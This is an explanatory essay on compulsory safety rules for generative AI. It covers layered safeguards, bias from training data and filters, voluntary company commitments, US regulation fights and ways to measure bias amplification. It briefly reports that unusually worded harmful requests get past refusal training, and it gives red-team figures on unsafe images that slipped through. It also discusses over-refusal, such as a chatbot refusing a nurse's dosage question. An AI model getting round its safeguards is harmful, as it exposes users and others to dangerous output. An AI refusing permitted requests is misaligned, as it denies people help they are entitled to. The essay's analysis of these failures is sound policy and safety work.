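# Compulsory safety rules for generative AI, and why no system can be fully safe or fair for every group of users

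## How generative AI systems are made safer, and where bias enters them

Generative AI systems, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney, produce text, images, sound or video in reply to a request. Each is built around a model, which is a very large collection of numbers. A computer adjusts these numbers little by little while processing enormous amounts of existing text or pictures, until the model can continue a sentence or turn a caption into an image. These systems can give dangerous advice and produce illegal pictures. They also show social bias, meaning that they systematically portray or treat some social groups worse than others. Companies therefore add safety measures, which are any steps that make harm less likely, including extra training, filters, age checks and human review. Lawmakers are now deciding whether to make such measures compulsory, and what they can sensibly require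 when no measure works every time or equally well for everyone.

Any such law has to say who must comply. For example, a staffing agency might offer its clients an online assistant for making brochures and job advertisements, and pay for access to a model that another company trained. The company that trained the model is the developer. The agency is the operator, the organisation that offers the system to users. (One firm can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.) A client who types "a picture of a 70-year-old worker" is the user. The system may also affect a fourth party, people in their seventies who are looking for work, because employers may see them a little differently after reading the brochure. These people don't use the system, so they haven't accepted its terms of service and have no button for reporting a bad answer.

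### One request, layer by layer

Much of what determines a generated image happens months before a user requests it, when the developer gathers the training data and discards some of it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the safety document for an image generator, describes filters that reduce personal information in the data and help keep out explicit material, such as sexual content involving minors. Filtering helps because a model cannot easily reproduce material it was not trained on, but the methods are crude. Developers sort billions of passages with word lists or with small programs that score each passage for toxicity or general quality, and a quality score is a poor guide to safety. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) reports that one quality filter discarded 45% of all sentences but kept 69.3% of those that other filters classed as harmful. Discarding 45% of sentences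 at random would have kept about 55% of them.

After this first training, a model will continue almost any text, harmful or not, so developers train it again on human judgements. In the best-known method, people compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the main model until the second model scores its answers highly. Some of the judgements now come from other AI models that apply written principles. This further training makes a chatbot refuse a plainly worded request for a bomb recipe, but it fails more often when the request is worded in an unusual way. It can also cause over-refusal, in which a chatbot refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, a chatbot may refuse to tell a nurse which dose of a painkiller is lethal.

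Further training also does little about harms that the raters did not notice. Hong and Choi (2025), in *An exploratory semantic analysis of age-related stereotypes in OpenAI’s GPT 4o model*, raise the concern that current methods remove openly toxic language but leave subtle stereotypes in place. The model they tested described people aged 60 and over as warm but less competent than younger adults. Because the wording was largely positive, a rater looking for insults would find nothing to reject.

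The system puts other text in front of the client's words before sending them to the model. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developer's instructions outrank the operator's, which outrank the user's. The agency might write that the assistant must give no legal advice and that people in pictures should look professional. Instructions like these suit risks that are specific to one business and hard for a developer to foresee. But they are only text, and models follow them less reliably when the rules are complex or the conversation is long. Perhaps no one involved sees all the instructions, because the developer may not know what the agency does with the model, the agency cannot read all of the developer's instructions, and the client sees neither set.

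Some systems also have a memory, which carries details from earlier conversations into new ones. Memory can help with safety, for instance when a user who mentioned a heart condition last week asks about exercise today. But it may also give two people different pictures when they type the same words. In *Designed to exclude?*, De Ninno, Melis and Belotti switched memory off before asking ChatGPT for images of everyday activities, so that earlier data would not affect the results. That was sound practice, but the experiment doesn't show what a user with two years of stored conversations would get.

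Developers also use filters that run while the user waits. In OpenAI's image system, a language model checks the request and refuses it if it breaks company policy. A separate monitoring model checks the text and pictures that go into the generator, then checks the finished image before the user sees it. OpenAI tested the system with prompts written to provoke forbidden images. Of these, 77.0% produced an acceptable image, the filters blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% showed the user an unsafe image. The unsafe share was highest, at 2.86%, for prompts about violent and nonviolent wrongdoing. Because every prompt was an attack, these figures do not estimate how often ordinary users see such images, but they do show that a large developer still finds failures in its own current product.

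The request for a 70-year-old worker would probably pass every one of these checks, even if the resulting picture were stereotyped. OpenAI reports results for nine categories, including sex, hate, violence and self-harm, but none covers stereotyped portrayal. Adding a tenth would not be enough, because the filters check one picture at a time. A single picture of a stooped man in a cardigan, sitting in poor light, can be a fair portrayal, and the problem shows only when many pictures look like that. *Age does matter* (Linares-Lanzman, Carbonell Mateo and colleagues, 2026) found such a pattern in Midjourney images, where older people appeared in dimmer light and were more often passive than people of unstated age. *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (Sojib, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that a young protagonist does not make any single story biased, but that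 the same choice across hundreds of stories is a reason for concern.

The last layer, monitoring, begins after the system has answered. OpenAI uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for signs that someone is seeking help with biological weapons, and suspends some accounts. It also puts an invisible watermark in its images, which helps others identify where they came from. Monitoring can detect a pattern across many messages that look innocent individually, but it comes too late to protect the first victim. This kind of monitoring also looks for misuse, so it isn't designed to catch a case like that of the agency's client, who has misused nothing.

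Developers stack these layers because they expect each one to fail sometimes. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), part of an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this strategy defence-in-depth. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes the usual comparison to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. The layers give less protection when they share the same weaknesses. Suppose three filters each miss one harmful request in ten. If their misses are unrelated, one harmful request in a thousand gets past all three. If they all miss the same requests, one in ten gets through, and the second and third filters add nothing. With stereotyped portrayals, the layers miss almost exactly the same cases.

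### Where bias enters

Surveys of the field usually start with the data. *Deconstructing The Ethics of Large Language Models* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2024) defines the fairness problem as societal biases in training data that can harm marginalised communities. There is good evidence of such biases. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, YouTube and other sites, and found that women appear younger than men across occupations and social roles, although the US census shows no systematic age difference between men and women at work. In one collection that researchers assembled to train image software, women appeared about five years younger than men, according to automatic age estimates. A model trained on such pictures has few examples of older women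 at work, which may be one reason two thirds of the older people in the Midjourney images were men.

Text has its own distortions. Sojib and colleagues cite an analysis of two centuries of American English in which portrayals of older people grew more negative over time. Some groups are both scarce in the data and badly described. *Data Caricatures* (2025) finds that African American Language, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak, is often underrepresented and misrepresented in openly available training collections. Age is unusual because the effect of scarcity depends on the request. If a user asks for "a worker", the model tends to leave out older people; when no age was specified, the typical protagonist in stories was 30. If a user asks for a 70-year-old, the model will produce one, but from a narrower range of examples.

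The data filters can narrow that stock further. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four training-data filters and three live filters, which screen requests and answers, on web sentences that mention gender or origin. They compared how often each filter flagged sentences about different groups, using only sentences that at least one training-data filter had flagged. Llama-Guard, a live filter from Meta, flagged 38.1% of the sentences that mention transgender people and 21.5% of those that mention people who are not transgender. It flagged 30.1% of those that mention women and 19.4% of those that mention men. The other two live filters showed gaps in the same direction.

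Vocabulary probably explains part of the gap. The live filters tended to flag the same sentences as a simple list of sexual words, which removes any sentence containing a listed word, whether it comes from a pornographic site or a sex educator. Sentences about transgender people contained such words far more often than the comparison sentences did, so the gap may partly reflect the kinds of web page in the sample. However, two people who read 500 of the sentences would have kept 88.5% of those flagged by the training-data filters and 91.3% of those flagged by the live filters. These are not error rates for the web as a whole, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. Still, they suggest that the filters remove a good deal of text that a reader would find harmless or useful, and that some groups lose more of it than others. A safety measure can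 therefore be a source of bias, and a rule that simply demands stricter filtering could reduce a group's presence in the data. The audit did not cover age, so it does not show whether the filters treat sentences about older people the same way. According to Stanford University (2025), the researchers who studied online images also criticise companies for relying too much on simple filtering to deal with bias.

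The two readers in that audit, both linguistics students, agreed on 85% of the sentences. For the rest, about one in seven, the outcome depended on who was reading. The judgements used to train a model further also depend on who makes them. Shown two pictures of a 70-year-old worker, one rater may prefer the kindly craftsman at his bench and another the woman running a building site. Together, thousands of such preferences give the model's output a consistent style. A developer that employs few raters over 65 gets few judgements from the age group pictured, and the training method itself will not reveal the gap.

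Operators, who come last in the chain, can add bias without meaning to. Neumann and colleagues gave six commercial models details about 50 social groups, sometimes in the operator's instructions and sometimes in the user's message. Every model described people with more bias when the details were in the operator's instructions, and the difference was greater in larger models. The staffing agency might add a line saying that its users are mostly retired, to get a suitable tone. That line could change what the assistant writes about workers, and a client who noticed would have no way to find the cause. Memory can have a similar effect without any instruction, because a system can pick up a user's age or religion from earlier conversations.

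### Four kinds of harm

The most direct harm is injury to a user. For example, a 70-year-old man asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen with his blood thinner, the chatbot wrongly tells him it is safe, and he has a serious bleed. A single wrong answer can cause this kind of harm, and the conversation is on record for someone to examine.

Unequal decisions about people are hard to see. When Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT write and score résumés, it gave older male applicants higher ratings. An employer who ranked real applicants this way could turn down an older woman who has never used ChatGPT. Her rejection would look unremarkable to anyone who couldn't compare many applicants' scores.

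A generative model can demean a group even when no decision is involved. The title of a paper by Sojib and colleagues quotes a sentence from a Llama model's story about career growth. Its tone is kind, but it presents the heroine Margaret's wish for new opportunities as surprising for a woman of her age. In other stories from the same collection, younger relatives made decisions for older characters to keep them safe.

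Finally, a system can give some groups worse service. Neumann and colleagues cite research that found that performance differs between languages, accents and cultural contexts. An older man with a strong regional accent who has to say everything three times to a voice assistant gets less from the product than his neighbour does, even though it has not insulted or injured him.

Neumann and colleagues themselves use a simpler division that counts poor service as one form of unequal allocation. Separating the two helps when drafting a law because they affect different people. Poor service and injury affect users, who often know that something went wrong and can complain to the operator. Unequal decisions and demeaning portrayals mostly affect people who never see the output, so an operator that waits for complaints will hear little about them.

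## Deciding whether safety measures should be compulsory

If the staffing agency's brochure makes employers think less of job-seekers in their seventies, neither the agency nor the developer loses money. Economists call this kind of harm an externality. It falls on people outside the transaction, so the buyer and seller have little reason to reduce it. Laws against factory smoke exist for the same reason.

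Users choose to use a system, but they can't inspect it, and a single picture won't reveal a pattern of bias. Buyers who can't tell whether a system was carefully tested won't pay extra for the testing. Independent ratings could solve part of this problem without a law, if developers gave the raters enough access.

Competition can make companies less willing to test voluntarily. Suppose that two rival operators would each need two months and $1 million to test their assistants on older users. If both test, neither loses customers to the other, but an operator that tests alone loses $5 million in sales to the rival that launches first. Each might be willing to test if the other did, but neither wants to go first. A law requiring both to test would prevent the $5 million loss, though each would still have to spend $1 million. Such a law works less well when it doesn't cover some competitors.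 According to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), President Trump delayed an order that would have set up a reporting system, even though reporting would have been voluntary, because he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China.

### The record of the White House commitments

Companies could avoid this problem without a law if they all made the same promise and kept it. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, made eight voluntary commitments on generative AI to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to have testers attack their models (known as red-teaming), mark AI-generated images and audio, report what their models can and cannot do, and study risks to society.

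Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for public evidence that AI companies had kept these commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

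| Share of indicators met | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83.3% | OpenAI |
| 80.0% | Anthropic |
| 76.7% | Google |
| 73.3% | Microsoft |
| 66.7% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53.3% | IBM |
| 50.0% | Adobe, Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43.3% | Cohere |
| 36.7% | Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13.3% | Apple |

The average was 53.3%. (In one passage Wang and colleagues put Adobe at 36.7%, but their averages come out right only if it scored 50.0%.)

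A low score does not prove that a company broke its commitments, because only one of the eight required it to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. Some of the scoring, however, was generous. Companies that make no image or audio models got full credit for marking such content. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

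The scores on individual indicators fit the argument about competition. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their testers had covered every risk area on the White House list, and only Google and Inflection showed that their trust and safety teams had adequate resources or authority. Lack of money cannot explain all the low scores, since Apple, one of the richest companies in the world, came last, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

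The companies promised almost nothing on bias. The title of the seventh commitment mentions harmful bias and discrimination, but its text commits companies only "generally" to goals such as advancing privacy and protecting children. Wang and colleagues drew four indicators from this commitment, on safety teams, safety research, privacy and children, so a company could earn all four points without measuring bias.

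The study covers a single date, so it can't show whether any signatory dropped a promise. It does show that outsiders had no way to check, because the White House set up no monitoring. After a year, MIT Technology Review questioned the first seven signatories. Six replied, and it found more evidence of red-teaming and watermarking than of information sharing or public reporting. These findings are a good reason not to rely on promises, but they aren't evidence that laws work better. Vague wording would weaken a law as well as a promise, and Wang and colleagues themselves note that there is still little evidence comparing voluntary with mandatory rules for AI.

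### Objections to compulsion

Compliance costs are hardest on small firms. If a yearly audit costs $200,000, a developer with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.002% of it, while a start-up with $1 million spends 20%. The start-up may close, leaving the large developer with one fewer competitor. Lawmakers can exempt small firms, or make developers do the testing so that a thousand operators don't each repeat it. Both options leave gaps. A company with five employees can run a companion chatbot, one that keeps up a personal relationship with its users, and seriously harm a few thousand of them. Developers also can't test instructions that operators haven't written yet, and Neumann and colleagues found more bias when details about a group appeared in operators' instructions. A threshold based on the number of users and the type of use would match the risk more closely than one based on revenue.

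Others argue that existing law is enough. A man who bleeds after bad advice about ibuprofen can try to sue, discrimination law applies to employers who rank applicants with software, and families have brought cases over deaths. Courts can also examine what went wrong, whereas a legislature has to predict it. The threat of damages may also change products. Character.ai, a companion chatbot company that families have sued, told Tech Policy Press that it removed open-ended chat for users under 18 in 2025. It may have had reasons other than the lawsuits.

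A lawsuit needs a claimant who knows about the harm and can prove its cause, and the older woman whose résumé scored too low is unlikely ever to find out. A demeaning story about Margaret does no single reader enough harm to justify a lawyer's fee. Liability therefore works best for injuries to users and poorly for harms to outsiders, so the case for a statute is strongest when outsiders are harmed. A statute can also support lawsuits, because the test records it requires a company to keep can later serve as evidence.

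In the United States, free-speech protections limit how far compulsory safety rules can control a model's output. Courts are most suspicious of laws that single out speech for its content, and a law requiring favourable portrayals of older people would do that, whatever its motive. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unsettled whether a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, are also speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* warns that an administration could secretly demand changes to a model's content as a condition of allowing its release.

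Much of a safety law can avoid the free-speech objection, because duties to test a system or keep records do not prescribe its output. Duties to publish can still raise the objection, since they force a company to speak. Employment law already covers scoring job applicants differently by age, which is conduct rather than speech. The objection is therefore strong against rules on how stories and pictures portray people, but much weaker against rules on decisions about people.

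### Rules shaped by the companies they bind

Even supporters of regulation worry that companies will end up writing it. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared chatbot bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho. All six closely resembled a law Oregon had just passed, but with changes that suited the industry. Every bill except Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service, which could cover popular products from Google and Meta. The bills also restricted legal action by victims, and the most restrictive let only the state's attorney general enforce the rules. Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona.

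The similar wording suggests coordination, but Transformer did not establish who wrote it, and Google did not answer its questions. A vice president of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had seen no model bill and that Google had simply been consistent about what it wanted. Six months later, McQue (2026) reported for the US broadcaster NPR, in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, that technology companies were trying to word state safety rules to exempt some of their key products.

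This kind of lobbying can be inexpensive. According to Tech Policy Press, the trade groups Chamber of Progress and TechNet each reported spending nearly $200,000 lobbying California's legislature in the first half of 2025. The spending covered many technology bills, including two on companion chatbots.

A weak law can be worse than none if it persuades legislators that they have dealt with the problem. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance, which wanted a different bill in Hawaii, told Transformer that such laws would end up "cementing the status quo". Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026) reports that the sponsors of the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law, held back a section on outside audits that they thought had become too weak. Lawmakers from other states in the chat had feared that the section would limit how strict later audit laws could be.

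Although this is a good argument against a bad bill, it is a poor reason to go back to promises, because companies have even more control over those. A bill is at least public, and its drafter can check for convenient gaps by listing the state's ten most popular chatbots and seeing which ones the definitions leave out.

### The price of a blocked answer

Safety measures also make AI systems less useful, mostly by causing them to refuse harmless requests (over-refusal). Suppose a hypothetical rule would prevent 50 serious injuries a year, and lawmakers value preventing each one at $1 million, for a yearly benefit of $50 million. The filters needed to comply would also block 2 million useful answers a year. Dividing $50 million by 2 million gives $25, so the benefit outweighs the loss if the blocked answers are worth less than $25 each on average.

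The rule can fail this test even if most refusals cost users very little, such as the minute it takes to find a recipe elsewhere. If 5% of the blocked answers concern health and cost $600 each in delayed treatment, those 100,000 answers cost $60 million, and the rule fails even if the others cost nothing. The break-even price also depends on guesses. It falls to $10 if the rule prevents only 20 injuries, and to $20 if it prevents all 50 but companies spend $10 million a year on compliance.

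Even a rule that passes can leave one group worse off. Suppose a blocked answer costs $10, most of the injuries would have happened to teenagers, and most of the blocked answers are replies to older people asking about their medicines.

| Group | Injuries prevented | Benefit | Answers blocked | Cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers | 45 | $45 million | 0.5 million | $5 million | $40 million gain |
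| Users over 65 | 5 | $5 million | 1.5 million | $15 million | $10 million loss |
| Both groups | 50 | $50 million | 2 million | $20 million | $30 million gain |

A lawmaker who judges this rule by its total effect will pass it, while one who refuses to make older users worse off will reject it, even if both do the arithmetic correctly. A third might apply the filters only to teenagers, but the system would then have to identify them. Some people would also object to adding the two kinds of loss together at all. At $25 each, 40,000 blocked answers cost as much as one serious injury, yet many people would accept that many small annoyances, or more, to prevent the injury.

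Operators left to decide for themselves will tend to choose weaker filters than weighing all the benefits and harms would support, because they hear from customers annoyed by refusals but do not pay for injuries unless someone sues. The benefits lost to filtering are therefore a reason to design a rule carefully rather than leave the choice to operators.

### If nobody can make a system fully safe

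A law can require developers to reduce harm even though no system can be fully safe. OpenAI's image filters let a few unsafe pictures through, but that is not a good reason to switch them off. Some people argue that the law should not require safety at all, because full safety is impossible. Their argument does hold against a law that demands zero failures, since every developer would be breaking it from the first day and officials could punish whichever company they liked.

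Withholding a system until it is safe can put people at greater risk, because of what they would do without it. Those who call for this overlook that risk. Suppose that a chatbot answers one medicine question in 200 wrongly, and that a man with no one else to ask would guess wrong one time in five. Banning the chatbot would make him 40 times as likely to get a wrong answer. A ban makes more sense for a single function that does grave harm and has negligible benefit, such as making sexual images of children.

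Regulators of cars and medicines accept some residual risk, the risk that remains after safety measures. Driving is legal in the United States even though tens of thousands of people die on the roads each year. US carmakers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and the regulator checks some vehicles and can order recalls. Before a company can sell a new medicine, it must produce evidence, and the regulator decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks for a stated use. Warfarin, a common blood thinner, carries a prominent warning that it can cause fatal bleeding, but doctors still prescribe it because it prevents strokes.

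The medicine model is an awkward fit for generative AI. Warfarin stays the same after approval and has a short list of uses, whereas a developer may change a chatbot several times a year and users keep finding new things to ask it. The car model of standards, self-certification and recalls suits most generative AI systems better, with approval in advance for a few dangerous uses. But for decades American crash tests relied mainly on dummies built like an average man, so a car could pass while protecting smaller people less well. An accepted level of risk for an AI system can similarly hide a difference in safety between younger and older users.

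### Federal policy and the fight over state laws

Companies also object that state laws conflict. An operator with customers across the country might need different warnings and reports in each state, or might follow the strictest state's law everywhere, which would let one legislature set policy for the rest. States reduce the problem when they copy each other, as they did with the six bills based on Oregon's law. A single federal law would reduce it further. But if Congress overrode state laws without replacing them, users would be left with voluntary commitments.

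Federal policy is still formally voluntary. President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to test the hacking abilities of advanced models and decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), that part of the order does not authorise compulsory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that developers may decline to take part, the definition may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks. The framework also concerns cybersecurity, so stereotyping every worker over 70 would not bring an image generator under it.

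In practice the government has gone further. On June 12 the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, forcing the company to withdraw them until July 1. Two weeks after the controls began, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, then got approval for a broad launch in July. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by the legal site Lawfare, calls this a de facto licensing system. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two sources are not independent, but Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached the same view in June.

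The description seems fair, because a company that needs the government's agreement before a launch is in much the same position as one that needs a licence, except that it can't read the criteria. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that officials finished the framework in August but did not publish it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that they later withheld key documents from a nonprofit that had sued for them. The testers' independence is also in doubt. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes a request that staff at the federal AI safety centre report informally to a White House office. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but he wants Congress to add disclosure and review by the courts. Just Security explains that a binding permit system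 would need a basis in statute. Developers have faced compulsion even without a licensing law, and they lack the protections that such a law could give.

The campaign against state laws began before the June order. In August 2025, OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing the White House and Congress to block state rules, according to *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (Bloomberg Government, 2025). That November, Republicans in Congress were again circulating language to stop states enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). On December 11, Trump signed an order intended to override or penalise state rules that his administration considered burdensome. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) expected states to challenge any concrete steps under it. EPIC, a privacy group, has since contested each of these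 federal moves, and argues that neither a president nor an agency can cancel state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*).

Congress does have the power to preempt state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June House proposal by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, which one safety group criticised for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Other bills would add federal duties. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, mentioned by the Congressional Research Service, would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment, and in April 2026 a Senate committee unanimously advanced a bill to protect minors from chatbots. According to the Center for American Progress, public distrust of AI is growing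 and increasingly takes the form of anger at data centres. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) covers a December panel at which a Utah lawmaker, an industry representative and a privacy advocate still disagreed about who should make the rules. Until Congress settles the matter, new American rules on biased output or chatbot safety will probably be written for states, and their drafters can expect a challenge from the federal government.

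## Measuring whether a system reflects or amplifies social bias

A state that regulates biased output may have to show in court that the output is biased, and by how much. Researchers measure bias in three main ways. They can send a system pairs of requests that differ in one detail, compare its ordinary output with real-world statistics, or run experiments on people who have seen the output. A system can do well on one of these tests and badly on another, so a law that requires only "a test for bias" lets the developer choose the one that makes its system look best.

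### Changing one detail

Suppose the staffing agency wants to know whether its assistant scores older applicants lower because of their age. A tester takes 200 résumés, makes two versions of each that differ only in the applicant's age, 35 or 60, and asks the assistant to score all 400. If the younger versions average 78 out of 100 and the older versions average 74, the four-point gap is due to age, because nothing else differs. The tester should repeat each request several times, since a system can respond differently to the same request.

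Age is harder than a name to change on a résumé without affecting anything else. A 60-year-old whose résumé lists only 10 years of work seems to have a long gap, which an employer might reasonably ask about. If the tester fills the gap with more jobs, the two résumés also differ in experience. Neither version is perfect, so it's sensible to run both and see whether the result holds.

In June 2024, Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT write résumés for 54 occupations and compared the ages it generated for applicants with women's and men's names. They used 16 women's and 16 men's names, matched for popularity, familiarity, ethnicity and perceived age, and repeated every combination 20 times, which gave 34,560 résumés. On average, applicants with women's names were 1.6 years younger, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.92 years less relevant experience than those with men's names.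 The age gap was similar, at 1.3 years, when ChatGPT also generated the applicant's name and gender.

They then had ChatGPT score nearly 40,000 of its own résumés from 1 to 100. Scores rose with age for both sexes, but by about 0.04 points more per year for men. Across a 30-year age difference, that adds up to 1.2 points, which matters little unless an employer interviews only the top five of 200 applicants. Young women scored higher than young men, so the bias did not run against women at every age. This second step is weaker evidence than the first. The analysis held occupation and name constant, but the résumés were no longer identical, and an older man's may have scored well because it described more experience. The study also used GPT-4o mini, a small model that OpenAI has long since replaced.

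Changing one detail in a prompt is particularly useful for testing portrayals that official statistics don't cover. There are no such statistics on lighting, for example, so testers could detect the dim light in Midjourney's pictures of older people only by comparing them with its pictures of people of unstated age. The tester still has to decide what to score. Recording only whether the wording was positive would have missed Hong and Choi's finding that GPT-4o described older people as warm but less competent.

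Not every difference is bias, though. A 70-year-old who asks about ibuprofen should get more warnings than a 30-year-old. A system can also give both of them the same bad advice, and comparing their answers would show no gap. Nor does comparing "a 70-year-old worker" with "a 30-year-old worker" show how often an older person appears when the client types only "a worker".

### Comparing ordinary output with a baseline

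To measure whether a system reflects or amplifies social bias, a tester sends it an open request such as "a worker" many times, counts how often each group appears, and compares the counts with a baseline, usually from real-world figures or the training data. Bias amplification is the gap between groups in the output minus the gap in the baseline.

Suppose that men hold 60% of the jobs in an occupation and appear in 85% of the generated pictures of it. If the gap is men's share minus an even split of 50%, it is 10 points in the occupation and 35 points in the pictures, so the amplification is 25 points. Some people instead subtract women's share from men's, which gives gaps of 20 and 70 points and an amplification of 50 points, so a rule has to specify which definition it uses. A system with no amplification reflects the baseline, including any inequality in it. Measurement cannot settle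 whether a system should do that or show men and women equally often, because that is a question about fairness.

Another baseline can change the result completely. In this invented example the pictures stay the same, with men in 85% of them:

| Baseline | Men's share of the baseline | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures in the training data | 80% | 5 points |
| Workers worldwide | 70% | 15 points |
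| Workers in the country | 60% | 25 points |
| An even split | 50% | 35 points |
| People who qualified this year | 45% | 40 points |

A developer would probably prefer to report 5 points and a campaigner 40, and both figures would be accurate, depending on the baseline. The training data is the right baseline for finding the cause, because it shows that the model added 5 of the 25 points by which the pictures differ from the country's workforce, and that the other 20 were already in the data. The cause doesn't matter to someone looking at a brochure, so the country's workforce is a better baseline in that case. Lawmakers should therefore choose the baseline before anyone runs the test.

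Real systems can amplify bias more than this. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for headshots of a financial manager, and 85% of the pictures showed White men. In the United States, men of all races make up 44.3% of financial managers. White men's share must be lower, so the amplification is at least 40.7 percentage points. In Britain, where about half of financial managers are men, it is at least about 35 points.

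The same subtraction works for pictures of older people. Two thirds of the older people in the Midjourney images were men, compared with about 45% of Americans over 65, which gives an amplification of about 22 percentage points. But men make up about 55% of Americans over 65 who still work, and using that baseline lowers the amplification to about 12 points. The first baseline suits pictures of grandparents, and the second suits the agency's brochures. It is hard to name a good baseline for fiction, because novelists have never matched their characters to the census. When nobody specified an age, the typical protagonist in the stories that Sojib and colleagues studied was 30, about nine years younger than the median American.

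Official statistics may also lack the figure testers need. The US census has no table of age by both gender and occupation, so Guilbeault and colleagues had to compare Google's pictures with census data by industry instead. In production and in services, women were older than men in every census year they examined, but the men were older in the pictures. The pictures therefore reversed the real age gap, which is worse than exaggerating it. People had judged the ages in the pictures by eye, and make-up or flattering photographs might have misled them, so the researchers also checked celebrities, who are a poor sample of working people but whose birth dates are public. The women were still younger than the men, by 6.5 years on the film site IMDb and 3.3 years on Wikipedia.

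### Averages that hide amplification

Averaging over many occupations can hide amplification. Suppose women hold 30% of the jobs in one occupation and 70% in another, and a system shows women in 10% of its pictures of the first and 90% of its pictures of the second. The average is 50% for both the jobs and the pictures, even though the system has exaggerated the imbalance in each occupation by shifting women's share 20 points.

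Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, measured two kinds of error separately. They had GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium invent more than 1.5 million people in 41 American occupations, then compared each group's share of each occupation with 2023 labour statistics. For each group, they fitted a curve relating its share in the output to its real share. The curve's height shows whether the model gives the group too many or too few jobs overall. A slope above 1 means the model exaggerates the differences between occupations.

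On average, White workers were 31 percentage points below their real share and Black workers 9 points below, while Hispanic workers were 17 points above and Asian workers 12 above. The models also exaggerated, making nearly all housekeepers Hispanic and usually giving an occupation a single dominant gender. The Stable Diffusion pictures, by contrast, showed many White men, so a drafter can't assume that bias always runs in the familiar direction. A rule that tests only for under-representation of minorities would have missed the excess of Hispanic housekeepers. The profiles included an age, but the audit compared only race and gender, so it doesn't show whether the models gave older people too few jobs.

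Glickman and Sharot tested one reason why models exaggerate bias. They trained an image-recognition network to label groups of faces as more sad or more happy. When the training labels were accurate except for a 3-point bias towards "sad", the network's answers had the same bias. When the labels were random with the same small bias, the network called every group sad. This makes sense because when the pictures don't help predict the label, a model gets the most answers right by always giving the more common one. A chatbot that portrays nearly every housekeeper as Hispanic may be exaggerating for a similar reason, but chatbots are trained differently and the experiment doesn't prove it.

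### Measuring the effect on people

A biased picture does little harm if it doesn't change anyone's opinion. To measure whether it does, researchers randomly assign some people to see the picture and others to see something unrelated, then compare the two groups' judgements.

Guilbeault and colleagues ran an experiment with Google's image search, which is not generative but supplies similar pictures. They recruited a nationally representative sample of Americans, 459 of whom finished the task. One group searched for pictures of occupations, uploaded one for each, and estimated the average age of people in that job. The control group searched for things like apples and guitars before giving estimates. People who had uploaded a picture of a woman gave estimates 5.46 years lower than those who had uploaded a picture of a man.

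That figure overstates the effect of the pictures, because participants chose which picture to upload and may have picked one that matched what they already believed. The control group, which saw no pictures of workers, already guessed ages 2.15 years younger for jobs they associated with women. Seeing the pictures widened this gap by 0.84 years, a small but real effect that came from a single session. In the control group, the more people associated an occupation with men, the higher the age they thought ideal for a new hire (a correlation of 0.58), so beliefs about age could affect who gets a job.

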